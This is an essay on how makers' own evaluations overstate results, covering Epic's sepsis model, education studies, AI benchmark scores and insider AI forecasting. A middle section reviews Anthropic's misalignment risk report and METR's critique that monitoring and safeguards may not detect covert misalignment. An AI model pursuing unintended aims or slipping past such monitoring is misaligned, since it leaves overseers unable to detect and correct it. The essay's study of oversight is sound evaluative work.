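Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, the hospital software company Epic Systems released a model that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. One measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would get 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 27,700 of their own hospital's patients and got 0.63, with the model missing two thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

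That study became a well-known warning about untested medical AI, but it covered only one hospital, in Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems and got 0.82 to 0.92, so this time Epic had not overstated the model's performance. Epic had changed the model in response to earlier criticism, and each health system had adjusted it using its own past patients' records. The new model still raised many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to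 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

### Why makers get better results

Makers might test better products than outsiders do. That can't explain the gap in education, because Wolf and colleagues compared studies of the same programme, but several other explanations remain.

A developer can choose not to publish a disappointing study, whereas an independent researcher usually has to report the results to whoever paid for the work. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers leave bad results unpublished more often. Selective publication could produce most of the gap even if every published study is honest. Suppose a programme raises scores by 0.20 standard deviations, and study results vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the developer publishes only results above 0.20, the published results will average 0.32, or 1.6 times the true effect.

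The evidence that designers of tools for predicting violence leave poor results unpublished is weak. Singh and colleagues found a clear advantage for designers' own studies only among journal articles, which would make sense if designers didn't submit their failures. But only two of the designers' samples came from outside journals.

Makers also choose how to measure success. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, reviewed 645 studies and found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. A programme that teaches 200 words will look better on a test of those words than on a general reading exam. Wolf and Harbatkin's *Making Sense of Effect Sizes* (2023) found a similar gap, and could not explain it by how well schools delivered the programmes, the quality of the studies or the kinds of pupils.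 The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things. The education data therefore isolate the choice of test more clearly than they isolate any other explanation.

Epic's first sepsis model had a similar problem. Wong and colleagues suggest that it did worse in outside tests partly because Epic had tested it against non-clinical records of who had sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score higher by repeating the doctor's judgment.

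The choice of setting can matter as much as the choice of test. Outside scores for the first sepsis model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so a maker could get a good or bad result by choosing the hospital. Designers of tools for assessing violence risk may likewise test them on people similar to those they built them for. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for offence type, age and ethnicity, the estimated advantage for designers did not shrink, but it became less certain, which made chance a more plausible explanation.

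A tool's designers may get better results because they use it more skilfully, for example by training staff more thoroughly and following the manual more closely. Their results would then be genuine, but they would show what the tool can do in expert hands, while independent results would be closer to what most buyers will get. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training explained the difference, though they could have missed an effect because only 37 of the 104 samples had any report of training.

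Researchers may also favour a product, deliberately or not, when they decide which pupils to count. The Hechinger Report quotes a reading specialist's account of a study that dropped struggling pupils who did not finish the programme but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. Suppose two classes of 20 both average 60 points, and the programme has no effect. Removing five pupils who average 40 from the class using the programme raises its average to about 67. A researcher might do this to deceive, or because she believes the scores of pupils who left aren't evidence of whether the programme works. The results would be the same either way, so readers can't infer her motive from them. Rebecca Wolf thinks that there is some fraud, but that developers mostly believe in their products and want to show them at their best.

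Readers often don't know who had a stake in a study. Singh and colleagues found 25 studies whose authors included a designer or translator of the tool. None disclosed this, although some of the journals asked for such disclosures.

### Scores for AI models

An AI company that reports a test score makes similar choices, and it also chooses which version of the model to test and how much computing power to use. To measure how the company's involvement affects scores, researchers would have to repeat a large sample of companies' tests on the same models with the same settings. The best-known discrepancies are single cases that people remember because the gap was large, and usually something besides the tester had also changed.

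In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Just over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Version from before the release | Released version |
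| Computing power | Much more than usual | What customers could use |
| Problems | Possibly an earlier set of 180 | A later set of 290 |

OpenAI's announcement had also shown a lower score for o3 with less computing power, close to Epoch AI's result, but the 25% score got most of the attention.

Results from another benchmark suggest that changes to the model and its computing power could explain much of the gap. ARC Prize, a non-profit, ran its own puzzle test on both versions of o3. The early version scored 76% on the cheaper of two settings, and the released version scored 53% on a medium setting. ARC Prize said the released version was a different model, tuned for use in products.

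This doesn't rule out an unfair advantage for OpenAI on FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems and solutions.

The 10% figure was more useful to a customer deciding whether to pay for o3, while the 25% figure was more useful to someone judging what AI would soon be able to do, provided that the model had not learned the answers in advance. Similarly, if a developer tests its model for dangerous abilities with a large token budget and an outsider uses a small one, the developer's higher score will be closer to what the model can do. But developers aren't always better at elicitation, as METR's comparison of scaffolding showed.

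A developer can also influence a test that outsiders run. On the website LMArena, members of the public compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, but the version it released publicly later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the site before the launch, though LMArena disputed parts of the study. Picking the highest-rated of many variants tends to overstate how good it is. If 27 equally good variants receive ratings that scatter with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high.

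### A second opinion on Anthropic's risk report

The most important judgments about a model often have no single score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assessed the danger that the company's models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The company had rated this risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

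Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

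A company and a reviewer can agree on today's risk and disagree greatly about next year's. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model with harmful aims, enough ability to act on them, and safeguards that fail. The company and the reviewer might estimate these three factors differently and still arrive at the same overall risk.

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has harmful aims | 5% | 20% |
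| Chance that it is capable enough | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 20% | 50% |
| Risk now | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Risk from a model that is certainly capable enough | 1% | 10% |

If the reviewer is right, the low estimate will no longer be valid once the company trains a much more capable model. Anthropic's report lists a related limitation, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

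METR had reached a similar verdict a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk from older models was low but disagreed with part of Anthropic's argument.

Unlike the independent studies in education, these reviews did not collect new data. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report. They could find weak arguments in it, but if Anthropic had missed something or left it out, they would probably have missed it too. Their agreement that the risk was low therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion less strongly than a separate set of tests would. This objection applies less to their criticisms, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to make its own case look worse than it was.

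Anthropic has replied publicly to a different METR report, which assessed how much AI speeds up the company's research. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, told a UK House of Commons committee in a letter that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report's conclusions. The letter did not address the review of misalignment risk.

### The limits of independent evaluators

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". Other METR projects have had more access and information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. But participation was voluntary, so a company with more to hide could have refused.

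Evaluators may also need the developer's permission to publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments. However, if developers can veto reviews in secret, the public may see only the favourable ones, as happens when unfavourable studies of teaching programmes are withheld.

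For its assessment of research speed, METR secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. Readers can therefore learn whether the redactions affect the findings, but they still can't check the conclusions. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, but said that Anthropic could not give the committee the missing information.

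Personal ties can compromise an evaluator even if it takes no money from the developer. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

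METR has made criticisms despite these ties, but it might have been harsher without the ties. A fair test would be to give the same private evidence to reviewers with no such ties and compare their estimates with METR's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. This would give them better information, but it could also make the problem worse, because they would spend more time with the people whose work they judge and might come to share their assumptions.

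Even an evaluator with its own data may have to rely on the maker's advice. In the 2026 sepsis study, the researchers followed Epic's recommendation to ignore the model's scores during a patient's first hour if an important blood test was not yet available. Epic recommended this because early scores had varied a great deal in its own tests. As a result, the researchers had to leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each health system and could not measure how well the model would have done for those patients.

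## When insiders predict better than outsiders

AI companies predicted how fast AI as a whole would advance more accurately than most of the people who dismissed their forecasts as hype in 2025. This is a reason not to discount everything an AI company predicts, even though makers' own tests tend to make their products look better than they are, and circus creators and the owners of small firms have expected too much of their own work.

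Insiders might predict test scores well because they can use models before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. During that time, an employee who wanted to predict how well the next models would do on a test could have run the test on GPT-4. Staff also know how much computing power their company has ordered and which experiments are working, while outsiders have to infer this from announcements.

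### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

Todd, a writer on AI, scored forecasts from several groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

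| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Todd | AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
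| Most forecasters | People would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI researchers | AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about both tests than most people who answered the same questions. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to foresee the advances in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

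Todd's method makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. He published his scores in October 2026, when a forecast for the end of December could already have proved too low but not too high. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may be too high, for example, but in October it still counted as within his range. The two test scores are also not independent evidence, because one better model can raise both. Still, these problems can't explain an error as large as forecasting 32% when the score had already reached 94%.

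The comparison with company leaders is looser than the others. People on a forecasting panel all answer the same questions, whereas leaders usually make predictions in speeches and interviews, where they choose the subject and the wording.

Some of the underestimation came from two mistakes that an outsider with public data could have avoided. Todd says he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% reaches 32% if it doubles four times, but only 10% if it gains two points four times. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

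### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the 90% forecast about seven months later, generously assuming he meant only Anthropic's code. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic added to its shared software, although some teams had reached 90%. It projected that the whole company would reach 90% 9 to 15 months after the forecast. That would be about two to three times as long as the 4.5-month midpoint of Amodei's range.

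Others judged the forecast differently. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly tally on the forum LessWrong, jessicata marked it false and did not consider lines of code a relevant measure. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose writer had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei's main mistake was oversimplifying.

Amodei also misdescribed how much of Anthropic's code AI was already writing. In autumn 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly. He presumably had access to better figures than any outsider, but inside knowledge improves a public forecast only if the insider reports it accurately. As Redwood Research points out, he had an incentive to suggest that his forecast had come true.

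### Other comparisons

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Four concerned AI, covering three test scores and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts were closer, but both groups had thought these results unlikely. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields.

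The experts' lead on AI may not have lasted. In spring 2026, the institute asked another panel when AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups expected AI to handle only 3- to 3.5-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR announced that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

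By contrast, most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata collected overestimated AI. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. But jessicata warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

The two tallies also measure error differently. One person in jessicata's collection gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and jessicata marked this false. OpenAI published an AI solution to one about nine months after the deadline, while the median researcher in the survey Todd cites had expected to wait until about 2054. The enthusiast was much closer on timing, but when predictions are scored by whether something happens by a particular date, a sceptic who says no is counted as right even if it happens soon afterwards.

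Forecasters can also expect one development too early and another too late. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted extremely rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their own measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 75%, something they expected to take nine months takes a year. Yet the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

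### Knowledge or well-timed optimism

Company leaders may have predicted well because they knew more, or because they are always optimistic and AI happened to advance quickly. People who expect slow progress seldom start AI companies, so a period of fast progress will make most AI founders look like good forecasters.

Earlier insiders did badly when progress was slow. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The archive lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it cannot show how often such people were wrong. But these men knew as much about the AI of their day as almost anyone,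 and they still made large errors.

The 2022 tournament offers a better test, because it included technologies that advanced slowly.

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025? | Yes | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
| What will hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost in 2024? | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
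| How much carbon dioxide will machines capture from the air in 2024? | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. We would expect this pattern if specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field whether or not it is advancing quickly. But the two sets of experts were different people, and a few questions aren't enough to confirm that tendency.

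To separate knowledge from optimism, researchers would need leaders' forecasts for many abilities, including some that barely improved. Suppose AI gets twice as good at five tasks over a year and no better at five others. A leader who predicts that all ten will double is right about half of them and may become known for those correct predictions, but a leader with real knowledge can say in advance which five will stall. Comparing leaders' forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that recent trends will continue, would also help. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat that rule. If leaders can't beat it either, their inside information adds little to their forecasts.

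### Predicting the pace and predicting what will matter

Even a leader who can predict the pace of AI may not know which ability of a new model will matter. Forecasters can usually extend the past trend in a test score, and the record score depends on the whole industry, so if one company's model disappoints, another's may still set the record. A new ability has no past trend to extend, and its importance depends on how people outside the company use it. Before ChatGPT's launch, Altman was right that language interfaces would be a big deal, but most of his staff greatly underestimated the product itself.

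Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a similar difference in a survey of 421 people. Around the start of 2025, they forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
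| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test results were fairly close, except for hacking. The forecasts of AI's effects were much worse. Forecast revenue was about half the true figure, and forecast public concern was about three times too high.

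The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Many had argued that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training, which was enough for the higher rating.

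A company's record of predicting the pace of AI well is a weak reason to trust its choice of which abilities to test. The best judges of a particular ability may be people who know the field but did not work on the model. The circus creators in Berg's study were in a similar position when they judged colleagues' acts, as were the Google engineers who bet on other teams' projects.

### Better estimates, equally overconfident

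Insiders can make better estimates than outsiders without knowing how wrong they might be. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology (IT) professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. People answered each question with a numerical range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

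On questions about percentages, the experts' ranges contained the answer only 44% of the time, and the novices' ranges 41%. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth, but they were also narrower, which almost cancelled the advantage. On questions about quantities, such as the number of students, experts did slightly better than novices, with 43% against 36%.

For example, suppose 50% of users will adopt a new feature. An engineer on the project predicts 55% to 65%, and an outsider predicts 60% to 90%. Both ranges miss the true figure, but the engineer's midpoint is off by 10 points and the outsider's by 25. The engineer is the better source for a company that wants a single figure, but neither range is a reliable guide to how low adoption could be. If experts' errors followed a normal distribution around the midpoints of their ranges, a range that contains the true answer 44%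 of the time would have to be about 2.8 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time.

People expect experts to do better than this. When McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to guess the results, they thought experts' ranges would contain the answer 75% of the time. Such trust can lead to bad plans. The paper mentions a large American manufacturer that planned a factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

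The experiment asked about existing facts rather than future events. But the paper also describes a study in which currency experts predicted exchange rates more accurately than novices, although the experts' 90% confidence ranges contained the actual rate no more often than the novices' did.

### When to combine forecasts

A company that has both an insider's forecast and an outsider's can use either one, average them, or try to correct the insider's bias. The best choice depends on how large the bias is and how much each forecaster's predictions scatter. Suppose an insider's forecasts of the percentage of users who will adopt a feature are 8 points too high on average, and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 6. An outsider's forecasts are right on average but scatter by 15. The mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the square of the scatter, is 100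 for the insider and 225 for the outsider.

| Forecast | Bias squared | Scatter squared | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 64 | 36 | 100 | 10 points |
| Outsider | 0 | 225 | 225 | 15 points |
| Average of the two | 16 | 65.25 | 81.25 | 9 points |
| Insider with the bias removed | 0 | 36 | 36 | 6 points |

The biased insider is more accurate than the unbiased outsider, so showing that insiders are biased is not enough to justify replacing them. Averaging the two people's predictions helps a little. It halves the bias to 4 points, and if their random errors are independent, the squared scatter of the average is (36 + 225)/4 = 65.25.

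Removing the bias helps much more than averaging, and the company doesn't need to know the exact size of the bias. If it subtracts the wrong amount, the mean squared error is 36 plus the square of the mistake, so the corrected forecast beats the average of the company's and outsider's forecasts as long as the correction is within about 6.7 points of the true bias. Once the company has removed the bias, taking a simple average with the outsider's forecast would raise the mean squared error from 36 to 65.25.

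It is hard to know which direction the bias goes. Google's employees were too optimistic about their deadlines, but AI experts' forecasts in 2025 were already too low, so lowering them to correct for optimism would have made them worse.

A company can also ask more outsiders. If their errors are independent, averaging three predictions gives a mean squared error of 225/3 = 75, which is lower than the uncorrected insider's. Averaging seven gives about 32, which is lower than even the corrected insider's.

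Shared errors can remove these gains. If the insider's and the outsider's random errors have a correlation above about 0.42, perhaps because both rely on the same misleading test, their average is worse than the insider's forecast alone. The average is also worse if the outsider's forecasts, like the insider's, are biased upward, by more than about 3.8 points. If every outsider shares the insider's bias of 8 points, averaging in more outsiders cannot bring the mean squared error below 64. In the 2025 survey, the median of hundreds of forecasts put AI revenue at about half its true level. The survey had given everyone the same outdated starting figure, and many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew almost fivefold.

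## How an evaluation team can correct for closeness

Averaging an insider's forecast with an outsider's works best if the two forecasters make different errors, and subtracting an insider's bias works only if the company knows roughly how large it is. An evaluation team can learn how the errors differ and how large the bias is by writing forecasts down and checking them later. Researchers have mostly studied the nine steps described here one at a time and outside AI, so it is unclear how much an AI developer would gain from using them all.

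Suppose a team is assessing a new model that can list and price the contents of a room from a photograph. People making insurance claims would find this useful, and so would burglars who look through other people's holiday photos.

### 1. List capabilities with people off the project

The team can't forecast the effects of a use nobody has thought of, so it lends the model to people who didn't build it, such as colleagues on other products, an insurance assessor and a retired detective. Each of them lists what people might do with it, working alone so that the first idea doesn't influence the rest. In Berg's study, circus creators judged their colleagues' acts more accurately than their own. This is some reason to expect the approach to help, although judging ideas is a different task from listing them.

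Comparing the project team's list of uses with one made by outsiders gives a rough idea of how many uses both have missed. Suppose the project team lists 20 uses and the outsiders list 15, and 10 uses appear on both lists. The outsiders found half of the team's uses. If they also found half of all uses, the total is 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about 5 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will think of the obvious uses first.

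Eight outsiders working for half a day each use four of the company's working days. They usually list more uses than the team can test. The team can ask each person which five to test first, and keep the rest on file to check later whether it was right to drop them.

### 2. Write separate forecasts of ability, use and harm

| | Question about the room-pricing model | How the company will find the answer |
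|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can it price the contents to within 20% in at least 8 out of 10 test photographs? | Tests by two teams |
| Use | What share of users will try this in the third month after release? | Usage records |
| Harm | How many burglaries will police link to it in the first year? | Police reports |

If the team forecasts only the final result, two errors can cancel out and go unnoticed. Suppose it expects 10% of users to try the feature and 60% of those to succeed, but 20% try it and 30% of those succeed. Either way, 6% of all users succeed. The forecast looks accurate even though both estimates were off by a factor of two, and the errors may not cancel next time.

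Staff should write their forecasts before testing begins, because hindsight bias will soon change what they remember expecting. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) recommends defining exactly what would settle each question and having reviewers check the wording. It also suggests starting with questions about the next quarter instead of the next year, so that forecasters get feedback sooner.

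The team needs two forecasts of harm, one with the planned safeguards and one without them. It can usually check only the first, but having both puts on record how much the team expected the safeguards to reduce harm. That makes it harder to claim afterwards that the safeguards prevented every harm that didn't occur.

Writing good questions takes time. Dan Schwarz, interviewed in Collier's *Behind the scenes*, calls it a major bottleneck for forecasting sites and researchers. Many questions are so trivial that every good forecaster soon reaches the same answer. Others measure the wrong thing. For example, police rarely know how a burglar chose a house, so the company would learn very little from a year without any linked burglaries.

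### 3. Start from similar past cases

The analysts Åstebro and Koehler studied judged each invention on its merits and gave too little weight to how rarely inventions succeed. To avoid this, a team can start with what happened to similar features and then adjust for how the new one differs.

Hu, Acimovic and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting new product life cycle curves*, tested a version of this with the computer maker Dell. Using three and a half years of orders for 170 products, about 4 million units, they grouped products whose sales rose and fell in similar ways, then forecast each new product from the typical curve of its group. Simple shapes worked best, including a triangle, in which sales climb to a peak and then fall. The average error was about 2% to 3% lower than in Dell's own forecasts, so where Dell missed by 100 units, the method would typically miss by 97 or 98.

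Earlier versions of the study reported larger gains. Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product* (2017) gave about 9%, based on 133 products, and a 2017 version, *Forecasting Product Life Cycle Curves*, gave 3% to 4%. The final figure suggests that Dell's planners were already fairly good at forecasting products that resembled earlier ones.

The method also left the hardest part, estimating total demand, to the company. According to Kellogg Insight, the researchers took the shape of the sales curve from past products and scaled it with other information, such as that estimate. A team assessing an AI feature mainly wants to know the total demand.

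Past cases are also less useful for unusual products. O'Reilly's *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks* gives average accuracies of 72% for forecasts of cheaper versions of existing products, 63% for additions to a product line and 40% for products new to the world. These figures come from a survey, so respondents may have overstated their accuracy, but the order is plausible. Forecasters can compare the room-pricing feature with similar products, such as apps that identify plants, but ChatGPT had few precedents, and a forecaster who started from earlier research previews would have guessed far too low.

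Gathering the past cases takes little work if the company has kept records. But the team can get almost any answer it likes by choosing which cases count as similar, so someone outside the project should choose them before seeing the team's forecast.

### 4. Ask for reasons to reject as well as accept

A team that has worked on a feature for months can easily explain why people will want it. Before forecasting, each member should also list reasons people might reject it. For instance, insurers may insist on their own valuation, or users may not want to upload pictures of their bedrooms. When the team assesses a danger, members will be tempted to conclude that it is small, so they should list reasons it might not be.

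The evidence for this step is indirect. Eric DeRosia and Ryan Elder found that managers who pictured customers using a product became too optimistic about it. According to the American Marketing Association, the two researchers also tested a structured way of analysing a product that let managers consider customers' needs without this bias. This suggests that assessing a product differently can reduce optimism, but a structured analysis is not the same as a request for reasons to say no.

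Short points are safer than stories because a vivid account of how a product succeeds tends to keep its influence, even if the writer then describes the product's failure just as vividly.

A company can test this step on its own staff. Half of the forecasters, chosen at random, list reasons to accept first, and the other half list reasons to reject first. If the first group predicts 24% use and the second predicts 16%, the order has probably moved the forecasts by several points. The step takes about an hour. It can make forecasts worse if they are already too low, as AI experts' forecasts were in 2025, because more reasons for doubt would lower them further.

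### 5. Collect forecasts privately or through a market

If the head of a project gives her forecast first in a meeting, others may shift their forecasts towards hers. The simplest protection is for everyone to submit a forecast privately before any discussion, and for the team to take the median. This takes a few minutes per person, but it doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, so the forecasters should include people from other teams.

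An evaluation team could also run an internal prediction market, which is more elaborate. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that, in the best cases, company markets cut the squared error of experts' forecasts by about a quarter. Even small markets can work. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) describes one at Siemens in which traders correctly expected the company to miss a software deadline that its planning tools had suggested it could meet. Between 20 and 60 people traded in that market and a similar one at Hewlett-Packard.

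With so few traders, someone who wants to buy may find nobody willing to sell. A common remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. For a yes-or-no question, one widely used formula is

price of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*y* − *n*)/*b*</sup>)

Here *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" securities that the program has sold, and a larger *b* makes the price move more slowly. With *b* at 100, the price starts at 50% and reaches 70% once traders have bought 85 "yes" securities and none of the "no" securities. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared this automated design with an ordinary exchange, using 147 questions and more than 1,300 forecasters. The automated design was more accurate, especially when a question was new or had attracted few traders.

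Somebody has to maintain an internal prediction market, write its questions and keep it from taking up too much of people's time. Yagudin and colleagues advised Upstart, a lending company that uses AI, against an internal market except in limited cases. For an evaluation team with a dozen forecasters, private forecasts are probably enough.

### 6. Watch newcomers use the model

The first five steps rely on people's judgment. In the sixth, the team finds 20 people who have never used the model, gives them a goal, such as pricing a living room for an insurance claim, and offers no instructions. It records what they type, where they get stuck and whether they succeed. If 6 of the 20 succeed, the true rate among similar people is probably between 15% and 52%. That range is wide, but it would still show a team that expected 80% that its estimate was probably too high.

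Telling the staff to imagine being a newcomer would be easier, but it may not make their judgments more accurate. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on how well people understand one another, with tasks such as recognising fake smiles and predicting a spouse's preferences. Trying to take the other person's perspective did not consistently improve accuracy. If anything, it made people slightly less accurate, and it sometimes made them more confident. Yet when 336 people were given descriptions of such tests, about 68% predicted that it would help. Talking to the other person did improve accuracy.

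The participants who imagined another person's view relied less on their own, but they were no more accurate, because what they used instead was no better. Relying less on one's own view can even reduce accuracy. Eyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had assumed their spouses agreed with them.

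Imagining the customer can make managers rely more on their own tastes when they predict what consumers will want, as Hattula, Herzog and colleagues found in *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences*. Their four experiments covered decisions such as product development and pricing, according to one of the researchers, writing for Imperial College London. Telling marketers to ignore their own preferences helped those who were sure of their preferences but tended to backfire with those who were not, according to the American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect*.

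These studies conflict on whether imagining another person makes people more or less self-centred, but either way, imagining someone gives them no new facts. Suppose an engineer pictures an elderly customer pricing the contents of her home. If the engineer doesn't know that such customers tend to photograph one object at a time, she will imagine the customer photographing the whole room. Watching a recording of three real customers would show her the mistake. It would also replace some of the clues that, as Tullis and Feder propose, people lose as they become familiar with the material.

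Recruiting and watching 20 people might take a week. The team needs new people for each round, because anyone who has already taken part is no longer a newcomer. Volunteers may also try harder in a test room than at home. The exercise tests whether people can use a feature, not how many will want to. When OpenAI shared an early version of ChatGPT with about 50 friends and relatives, the results looked weak.

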